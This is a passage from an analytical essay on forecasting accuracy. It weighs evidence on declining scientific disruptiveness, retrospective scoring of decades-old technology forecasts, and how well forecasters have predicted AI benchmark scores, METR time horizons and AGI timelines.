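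A small share of such errors can create a large trend. Suppose ordinary papers always average 0.02, but the share of papers wrongly scored as 1 falls from 20% to 3% as records improve. The overall average then falls from about 0.22 to 0.05, even though science hasn't changed.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the decline persists when they exclude papers without references and use the critics' database. Average disruptiveness still fell by about 16 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that a fifth of the entries they could check in that database were not research, including editorials, obituaries, *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* series. Of the 100 papers the critics had examined, 48 also appeared in Web of Science, the database used in the original study, and 45 of those had their references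 recorded correctly there.

This reply weakens the claim that recording errors explain the whole decline. The critics seem to have moderated that claim, since the title of their version in *Nature*, published in August 2026, says only that such errors "can partially drive" the decline. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, still quotes his colleague Vincent Ginis as saying that almost the entire decline disappears. Ginis adds that this does not prove science is becoming more groundbreaking.

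Part of the disagreement may be about scale. Using the critics' statistical model, Park and colleagues found a fall of 0.082 on an index that runs from −1 to 1. The fall looks small on a graph of the whole range, but most papers score close to zero, so a gain of 0.082 would lift a middle-ranked paper above 93% of all papers. Park and colleagues also point out that 0.082 is about the difference between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize.

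The comparison with Nobel Prizes gives the index only limited support. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, examined 302 prize-winning papers and found that the number of references and citations largely explained their high scores on the index. After they controlled for citations, a paper's rank on the index did not help identify the winners.

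Disruption scores are also hard to compare over time because papers now cite more earlier work than they used to. Suppose each of a paper's references has a 2% chance of appearing in any later paper that cites the original. With ten references, about 18% of those later papers will also cite at least one of them, but with 40 references about 55% will. The score falls even though later authors cite each reference at the same rate. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) make a related argument in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, and The Economist reports that after their correction, disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015. Park and colleagues did adjust for changing citation habits, so the dispute is about whether they adjusted enough.

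The index can also fail badly on real breakthroughs. In November 1974 two teams announced the discovery of the same particle in papers that cited each other. Almost everyone who later cited one paper also cited the other, and the index treats such joint citations as a sign that a paper relies on older work. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption*, reports that this moved both papers from the top 4% to the bottom 1%. Kim and colleagues' alternative compares all the work that led to a paper with all the work that followed it, and places both papers in the top 7%. Their method can't yet show whether disruptiveness is falling, because measuring changes over time would require costly retraining of the model.

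In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the index altogether. Even if their criticism goes too far, a forecaster could do little with the trend, because the index measures how later authors cite a paper, which has no known relation to how long a breakthrough takes to arrive. An average for all of science can also be wrong for a single field. Park and colleagues themselves cite studies that found disruptiveness rising in AI and in fetal surgery.

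## Long-range technology forecasts checked decades later

Farmer and Lafond scored forecasts they had generated by applying a rule to old data. Other researchers have checked published forecasts, often decades old, against what happened. These forecasts cover many technologies that have no cost curve, but they are much harder to score.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*. It listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that fewer than half had arrived in time.

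Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes how Albright reached this result. Eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 passed. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

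Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, later graded the same list. He judged that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred and that another 25% had come close. The 49% figure is near Albright's, so the panel was probably not unusually harsh. But counting the forecasts that came close would raise Hines's total to 74%.

Kahn and Wiener were far more confident than either score justifies. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, which could mean that they expected that many to come true or only that they thought that many had a good chance. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because of the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener offered even-money bets on these, give or take a factor of five, which implies chances between 17% and 83%. If these were all less likely than the original hundred, each of the hundred must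 have had a chance above 83%. On that reading, they expected nearly twice as many innovations as arrived.

### Why computing forecasts did better

Albright sorted the hundred forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, compared with about half or fewer in every other field. He argues that these technologies were already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967, and that both trends continued. Computing changed faster than the other fields, but it improved steadily enough for forecasters to rely on the trend.

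Fast improvement also keeps errors in dates small, as it did for transistor costs, even when the forecaster misjudges how hard something is. If an application needs ten times the performance the forecaster assumed, it arrives less than seven years late when performance doubles every two years, but 78 years late when performance improves by 3% a year. A forecast that looks 33 years ahead can still be useful with the first delay, but not with the second. The error stays small only while the fast rate continues. If the doubling time lengthened to ten years, the same mistake would make the application 33 years late.

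The scoring also favoured fast fields, because it did not penalise a forecast for "by 2000" if the innovation arrived early. The economist John Kay writes that someone who projected past progress forward from 1966 would have expected too much from materials, transport and drugs, but too little from electronics. Albright's panel rated the forecast of pervasive business computing among the best, but a company that planned for it to arrive around 2000 would have been many years late.

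The sample is also small, with a hundred forecasts in nine fields, or about 11 per field. If nine of 11 computing forecasts were right, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from 48% to 98%. Even if the true rate were 45% in every field, there would be about a 13% chance of at least one field having nine or more correct forecasts out of 11.

A second sample makes luck a less likely explanation. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare from five sources, including a novel, published between 1991 and 2000. Most were for the year 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 to 1. A forecast scored 1 if a working system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use anywhere in the world, even experimentally.

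The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. The difference is statistically significant whether half-true forecasts count as right (p = 0.004) or wrong (p = 0.035). These tests assume the forecasts are independent, but many of the successful ones relied on the same improvements in sensors and processors.

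*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though the reason was not clear from the data. Three samples now show the same pattern, but the computing forecasts in all three benefited from the same long run of progress in chips. The samples support the idea that a fast, steady field is easier to forecast, but they don't show that the next fast field will be as steady. The cost of DNA sequencing, for example, has fallen even faster than that of transistors, but much less regularly.

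### Whether something happens and when

A forecaster can be wrong about whether something will happen or about when. The consulting firm Tauri Group separated these errors in a study it did for the US Defense Department of 300 technology forecasts, and Fye and colleagues then published the study. A forecast counted as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

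By this rule, about 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those 11 or more years ahead. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when.

The rule helps explain why 14% is so much lower than Kott and Perconti's 0.76. Suppose someone in 1995 predicted a weapon for 2020 and it was ready in 2005. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks because the weapon existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the weapon arrived before their window opened in mid-2012. The failure matters more to a military planner. If a defence takes 15 years to build, a planner who started in 1995 and relied on the forecast would expect to finish ten years before the weapon arrived, but would actually finish five years after it.

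In 2018 the same firm, by then called Bryce Space and Technology, repeated the exercise for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 435 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years. They came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and covered population and economics as well as technology. About 35% of all the forecasts succeeded, compared with 37% of the 128 technology forecasts.

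Success did not fall as the horizon lengthened:

| Forecast horizon | Successful forecasts | Success rate | Allowed error at the longest or a typical horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% | 3 years either way |
| 11–20 years | 42 of 128 | 33% | 6 years either way at 20 years |
| More than 20 years | 94 of 260 | 36% | 9 years either way at 30 years |

The rule allowed three times as large an error at 30 years as at ten, so this does not mean that forecasters could date events as precisely at the longer range. With the same basic rule, long-range technology forecasts succeeded 14% of the time in one of the firm's two studies and 37% in the other. Open Philanthropy had chosen the later documents partly for their analytical rigour, which may account for some of the gap. Because the results differ so much, neither figure is a reliable base rate for new forecasts.

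Mullins also reports that forecasters were about as likely to predict an event too early as too late. But a timing error can be calculated only for an event that has happened. If someone predicted human hibernation for 2000, the forecast is already more than 26 years too early, but it can't be included in an average because its final error is unknown. Counting such cases would show that forecasters more often predicted events too early.

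### Can old forecasts be scored fairly?

Muehlhauser (2019), who commissioned Mullins's study while at Open Philanthropy, concludes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it is difficult to learn much from past forecasting exercises. Many of the forecasts are too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. They might have been right if wide access means thousands of users, but they were decades early if it means billions.

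Of the forecasts that Mullins's researchers checked, 41% needed moderate or heavy interpretation. Some seemed to predict things that already existed. Gordon and Helmer's RAND study, for example, predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon, but the US Army had introduced the bazooka in 1942. The researchers assumed they had probably misunderstood the prediction.

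When predictions are worded this loosely, their measured accuracy depends heavily on who scores them. Hines reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil judged 78% of his own predictions exactly right and 3% wrong. The programmer Dan Luu, grading Kurzweil much more strictly, put his accuracy at 7%. Differences in which predictions they counted may explain part of this gap, but hardly all of it.

Partial credit has a similar effect. Japan's government has run national Delphi surveys roughly every five years since 1971, and its researchers later checked the early ones. Within about 20 years, about two-thirds of the topics in the first survey had been at least partly realised, but fewer than a third had been fully realised. Kott and Perconti's score also rises with looser criteria. It is 76% as an average of the marks, 81% if every forecast that was at least half true counts as correct, and 89% if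 a forecast only has to have pointed to a promising area of research.

Kott and Perconti consider the last measure useful because a research manager needs to know which areas to fund, even if the predicted system arrives late. That is reasonable for a manager who can support many areas, but the measure is of little help to someone deciding when to replace a tank.

The average is also hard to interpret because of how they prepared the forecasts. Where a source had written that a technology might arrive if research went well, they changed this to say that it would. The list also contains opposing forecasts. One source expected electromagnetic guns on aircraft, while another said that neither ground nor air platforms would have them. At most one of these could be right, so we can learn something about the two forecasters from the pair, but a planner in 2000 could not have used it to decide which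 to believe.

Missing evidence could change the results even more. Mullins found 761 forecasts specific enough to assess but could verify the outcomes of only 435, of which 152 had succeeded. The success rate for all 761 would be 20% if every unverified forecast failed and 63% if every one succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but easily verified forecasts may have succeeded at a different rate from the rest.

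Most of the studies also lack a convincing baseline, meaning the score someone could achieve without special skill. A forecaster can get nearly everything right by predicting only the obvious. Kott and Perconti cite a study by Parente and Anderson-Parente of 18 predictions about mental health care made in 1981, of which 13 (72%) proved correct 30 years later. Someone tossing a coin for each prediction would do at least as well about 5% of the time. Fye and Mullins did compare their forecasts with random guesses, but Muehlhauser does not find those comparisons convincing.

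It is hard to tell from the studies which forecasting method works best. In Mullins's sample, quantitative trend analysis succeeded 48% of the time and expert opinion only 16%. But almost all the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's RAND study, so the gap may reflect that study more than expert forecasting in general. Half the successes for trend analysis came from a single NASA document. Without it, the method's success rate falls to 37%, about the same as for forecasts from computer models.

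| Study | Forecasts scored | Horizon | Test for a correct forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Up to 33 years | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues, long-range forecasts | Part of a sample of 300 | 11 years or more | Event within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins, technology only | 128 | 10 years or more | Event within 30% of the horizon | 37% |
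| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 30 years | System exists anywhere by the target date, with partial credit | 76% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 | 30 years | Prediction judged right or wrong | 72% |

Muehlhauser's criticism applies most strongly to the percentages in the last column, which cannot be compared with one another. It applies less to comparisons within one study, where the same people applied the same test to every field. The finding that computing forecasts succeeded more often than those in other fields is therefore more believable than any single success rate, although wording that was easier to satisfy could explain some of the difference.

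None of the studies counts what forecasters missed. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps their most serious limitation, because they consider failing to foresee a technology as serious as predicting one that never appears. A forecaster who made one safe prediction and overlooked ten breakthroughs would score 100%. To measure the omissions, someone would have to take an independent list of the important technologies that appeared and check how many the forecasters had mentioned.

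Muehlhauser would prefer experiments that collect long-range forecasts now, with precise questions and stated probabilities, and score them when they come due. The psychologist Philip Tetlock came close to this design in a long study of political and economic forecasts. He fixed the possible answers in advance, so he knew how well random guesses would do. But when he published his main results in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

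### Replacing the report with a forecast that never ends

In 2010 the National Research Council recommended "persistent" forecasting, in which a permanent system collects new evidence and continuously revises its long-range forecasts. A conventional forecast is not updated after publication, so it cannot take account of later events.

The system would be open to as many people as possible, because no single group can think of every disruption. A large and varied public would suggest developments that specialists might overlook, and experts would judge which ones mattered. Analysts would then choose signposts, which are observable events or thresholds that would make one possible future more likely. For a change in how cars are powered, these might include the price of petrol and the cost and performance of batteries. Decision makers would receive several possible futures and watch which signposts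 appeared, instead of relying on one best guess. The system would also keep its old predictions so that people could score them.

Continuously revising a forecast can help a planner only until the planner has to act. The random-walk formula for solar modules, with ten years of past data, gives a typical cost forecast error of a factor of about 3.2 at 20 years and about 2.0 at ten. A planner who needs ten years to respond would therefore benefit from a decade of revisions to a 20-year forecast before committing money. Later revisions would be more accurate, but too late for that decision.

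Revising a forecast also requires informative evidence to monitor. There is none when a breakthrough has no reliable precursor and its chance of arriving soon doesn't depend on how long people have already waited. Monitoring is more useful where progress can be measured, especially if the rate of innovation changes, because someone who revises the forecast every year can eventually notice a faster rate, while a finished report remains based on the old one.

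A system that monitors everything will also produce many false alarms. The council estimates that checking a million pieces of data for linked pairs could take a trillion calculations. If one unrelated pair in a million looked connected by chance, analysts would have about a million false leads. The council suggests filtering the data before collecting it, but a filter strict enough to make the work manageable could remove the unexpected signals the system is meant to find.

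Early versions of the idea had produced little when the National Research Council wrote its report. In 2007 the Defense Department funded X2, later renamed Signtific, which the Institute for the Future ran. The council said the system had not yet produced enough data for a meaningful analysis. *Popular Science* magazine ran a prediction market in which readers bet play money on future technologies. It attracted more than 37,000 users at its peak but closed in 2009 after about two years. Delta Scan, a British government project, was not designed to be persistent, and the council's committee found its forecasts insightful but not particularly surprising.

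TechCast, which has collected forecasts from volunteer experts online since 1998, lasted longer. It follows an approach George Washington University researchers had described in *The GWU Forecast of Emerging Technologies*, where a panel estimated when each of 85 technologies would arrive and how likely it was. In KMWorld's *The Future of the Future*, TechCast reviews its own first 15 years and reports that several technologies arrived within about three years of the predicted date.

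That would be good accuracy for forecasts made ten years ahead, but the record covers only technologies that have arrived. Suppose a panel predicts that ten technologies will arrive in 2010. If four arrive between 2007 and 2013 and the other six never do, every recorded arrival is within three years of its predicted date, although the panel was wrong about most of the list. TechCast also reports that its forecasts stayed fairly stable as the membership of its panel changed, which shows that the forecasts are consistent but not that they are accurate.

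There is some evidence that revising forecasts frequently makes them more accurate. Lerner, Robertson and Goldstein (2015), whose case studies Kott and Perconti cite, reached this conclusion. Part of any improvement is automatic, because a revised forecast is made closer to the event. A fair test would compare new and old forecasts made the same number of years before the event, or check whether the revisions led to better decisions.

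Later platforms have adopted much of the council's design. In Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which began in 2011, thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events and updated them as news came in. Muehlhauser notes that most of its questions ran for only one to six months, so its success is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts ten years ahead. SciCast, a prediction market for science and technology, lost its US government funding in 2015, before any long-range question could come due. Metaculus, a public forecasting site that opened the same year, records its users' forecasts as they change, but its first ten-year forecasts could not come due until 2025.

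## Forecasts of AI progress since 2021

Many of the old forecasts that Mullins and other researchers scored could not be checked for decades. AI forecasters often learn within a year or two whether they were right, because many of them predict scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests with known answers. The field has also sped up while they were forecasting it. Their record is therefore some of the best evidence of how well people notice a change of pace, although most of their forecasts look only a short way ahead.

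### Do advances in AI follow their datasets?

In *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016), the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross proposed a lead time for AI breakthroughs. For each of six well-known advances, he counted how many years earlier the main algorithm had been published and the main dataset assembled.

| Advance | Year | Years since the algorithm | Years since the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
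| Recognition of spontaneous speech | 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Near-human object recognition | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| Human-level play on 29 Atari games | 2015 | 23 | 2 |

On average, the algorithms were published about 18 years before the advances, while the datasets became available less than three years before them. Wissner-Gross suggested that the right algorithm often already exists in the literature and that researchers are waiting for good data. If so, funding better datasets might bring breakthroughs forward by many years.

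The 18-year average probably results from the cases he happened to choose. All six algorithms date from 1983 to 1992, while the advances are spread over 21 years, so later advances mostly have longer lags. A forecaster who inferred a 12-year lag from the first two cases would have expected the object-recognition result in 2001, 13 years too early.

The dataset lag is shorter and looks more useful, but zero to six years of warning would be too little for many planners. Wissner-Gross also started from successes and worked backward, so his list leaves out datasets that led to no advance.

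Deep learning fits his pattern. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its margin was so wide that most researchers in computer vision changed their methods. AlexNet came 23 years after its type of network (1989) and three years after ImageNet (2009). This is only weak confirmation, because the object-recognition case in the table used the same dataset and type of network.

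The transformer, the design behind today's language models, does not fit this pattern. Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI used it for GPT-3 in 2020, so the algorithm's lag was three years. Much of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, which had been saving web pages since 2008, so the dataset's lag was 12 years. If the dataset is dated instead from when OpenAI filtered the text for GPT-3, the pattern holds, but the lag is almost zero and the dataset would have given no warning of the breakthrough.

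Freethink's essay *There are no new ideas in AI* attributes all four big breakthroughs in language models to new sources of data. This may explain them, but the text of the web had been available for years before anyone had a good way to learn from it. A forecaster therefore could not have used its existence to predict when the breakthrough that relied on it would come.

Wissner-Gross forecast that existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to write long creative works and pass standardised exams within a few years, if they were trained on the right data. Machines can now do both, but they use the transformer, which did not exist when he wrote.

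### The MATH contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per benchmark. The hardest was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests, on which the best system then scored 6.9%.

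Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) reports that the forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1% and the best system reached about 68%. Progress was somewhat faster than they predicted in recognising actions in video, and somewhat slower on a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

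The MATH result came out on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic rather than too pessimistic, though only until the new result came out the next day. A benchmark record can jump like this because it depends on the single best published system.

Hypermind's website was partly to blame, because it limited how wide a range forecasters could enter on some questions. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, to predict the 2026 MATH score without any such limit. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

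The forecasters had almost no earlier scores on MATH to extrapolate from. A reader of Steinhardt's results suggested that they would have done better to start with how quickly scores on earlier benchmarks had risen after those benchmarks came out. On a reading test called LAMBADA, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. One case doesn't establish a base rate, but it would have shown that a jump like the one on MATH was possible.

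The forecasts did better in the second year. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score had reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of the forecast Steinhardt had published a year before, and that the MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. He ranked his own forecasts and those on Metaculus about equal, followed by those of AI experts and generalist forecasters in a separate tournament, and then Hypermind's. The true MMLU score was again far outside the range given by Hypermind's forecasters, although they had a month more information than he did.

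Steinhardt also checked whether his reasoning had been sound. He had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH, such as larger models and better methods of step-by-step reasoning, and added up their likely effects. Most of the improvements happened, but he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. His good results come from only two questions. In another AI tournament, Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus forecasters had done slightly better than chance, and that forecasts about two years ahead were not clearly worse than those less than a year ahead.

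### The 2022 tournament and the Olympiad

The separate tournament began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about the risks facing humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record on earlier questions. By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

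| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But the same general improvement in language models helped produce all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. The experts were less surprised, although they also gave the Olympiad result less than a one in ten chance.

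The same forecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the price was $7.50. Both groups expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Always predicting faster progress would therefore have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate forecasts worse.

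Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favours such rules.

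Gruetzemacher and colleagues left open whether forecasting success over short periods is evidence of success over longer ones. It is too early to tell from the tournament, but short-term accuracy did not settle participants' long-term disagreements. Those who did well on the early questions held much the same range of views about risks up to 2100 as those who did badly.

### What experts expected in late 2025

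The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In late 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

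The test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% means it solved five. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier systems had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. Five successes in 15 give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 62% for a system's underlying success rate. The experts were clearly wrong about the score, but they may have misjudged ability by less than the gap suggests.

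### How METR measures a time horizon

A benchmark score shows what share of a test a system can pass, which is hard to relate to useful work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead estimates how long a task a system can complete. It measures how long skilled people take on each task, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to AI systems. It fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

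p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *p* is the system's chance of success, and *b* sets how steeply *p* falls as *t* increases. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It measures how long the task takes a person, not how long the system spends on it.

In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the model's 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, *b* is about 0.84, and the model would complete about 91% of one-hour tasks and 32% of 40-hour tasks. A user who needed 99% reliability could give it only tasks of up to about four minutes, if the curve holds that far from the data. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% would therefore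 shorten the horizon more than 200-fold.

METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double depends heavily on which models it includes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for models released since 2019, but 89 days for those released since 2024. It also lists a horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Five more doublings would bring that to about 170 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work.

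| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold | 35 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 22 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 15 months |

Extrapolating from the most recent data therefore gives month-long tasks in early 2027, while extrapolating from the full record gives late 2028. The right choice of data depends on whether the rate really changed in 2024, and the fit alone cannot show whether the new rate will last. Longer records gave better forecasts for the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, but a trend fitted to a long record understates a recent acceleration.

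Errors in the horizon itself affect the forecast date less. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% reduction moves the forecast date of every milestone back by about a month.

A harder problem is the shortage of long tasks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. To extend the scale to a month, it would have to find people willing to spend a month on each task. If three people attempted each of 30 tasks, the human measurements alone would take 90 months of skilled work. By the time METR finished, the best systems might have exceeded that range too.

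Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that METR's time horizon describes real work. METR needs tasks that it can mark as passed or failed, which favours tidy problems over messy ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than METR's chart implies. In OpenAI's data, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted. The evidence covers only four months and two companies, and Naam could not include Anthropic because it had not released comparable data. He acknowledges that METR recognises the problem and is working on better tests.

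### Forecasting the horizon

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long the 80% horizon would be by the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published the Mythos result, which was already above the public's median forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

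Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days after 20 April implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as in METR's full record since 2019. With a doubling time of 131 days, the forecast would have been nearly six hours. The panellists seem to have either missed the faster recent trend or expected it to end, though they may have had other reasons for their figures.

Their longer-range forecasts imply an even sharper slowdown. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would rise from the Mythos result to eight hours in less than ten months. Some panellists might have doubted that progress would continue, and others that METR could still measure it.

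### Benchmarks that run out

A benchmark can become useless before a forecast about it comes due. Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best system scored about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that within 14 months OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no AI system had yet solved. If someone in July 2025 had asked forecasters to predict the best score in 2030, the question would still have years to run, but the answer could no longer distinguish a good forecaster from one who had merely expected rapid progress.

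The two scores come from different versions of the test. The first version had 50 problems, and Epoch AI's corrected version of June 2026 has 43. The update fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including those in easier tiers, and some of those errors could have caused correct answers to be marked wrong. The correction may explain some of the rise but is unlikely to explain most of it.

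Part of the apparent jump comes from the scale. A percentage score cannot rise above 100, so steady improvement looks slow near the bottom, fast in the middle and slow again near the top. Suppose a system starts at 7%, about what models scored on MATH in 2021, and its odds of solving a problem multiply by 7.4 each year. Its score would be 36% after one year, 80% after two and 97% after three. A forecaster who thought in percentage points would see a sudden leap followed by a slowdown, although the odds had grown at a constant rate.

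Forecasters could use the odds instead, but they would still need several scores well above zero to estimate the rate. A hard new benchmark rarely has these, because almost every early system scores near zero. By the time a trend is visible, the benchmark's useful life may be nearly over.

The 2022 tournament has the same problem. In addition to answering questions about 2024, participants predicted the best MATH and MMLU scores for 2030, and scores on both have already risen far above what most of them expected. Anyone who predicted a 2030 score near the maximum will probably do well, and the results will be weak evidence of who understood the later course of AI.

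### Forecasts of broader change

Some forecasts of AI's wider effects have erred in the opposite direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over all of a company's programming and then becoming superintelligent, or far more capable than humans, during 2027. It included many specific figures so that people could check it.

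*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on those figures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a development the scenario placed 21 months after publication would take 21/0.65 ≈ 32 months, and the scenario's 2027 events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75%, which by the same calculation gives a range from late summer 2027 to the end of 2028.

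The 65% figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions. Using individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse guide. They were also grading their own work. More importantly, slow progress on the early figures does not mean that the later events will happen, even after a delay. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay the scenario further unless AI sped up the research.

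The AI Futures Project's own dates have moved a lot. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. An automated coder is an AI so capable that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. A later update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the project's dates only slightly closer. Revising a forecast when new evidence arrives is sensible, but the first revision brought the date forward by about 18 months, which could be all the time a planner needs to respond.

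In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance of a general AI system by 2031. By July 2026, their median had moved to October 2032, although the median for a less demanding "weakly general" system was August 2028. The later date doesn't necessarily mean they thought progress had slowed, since the remaining wait was six or seven years in 2024 and about six in 2026. If forecasters believe the hazard is constant, their median date moves one year later for each year that passes without the event, even when they learn nothing else.

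The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates because it uses a stricter definition. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Together, these figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. Half of the conditional probability lies between 2039 and 2065, a range too wide for most planning.

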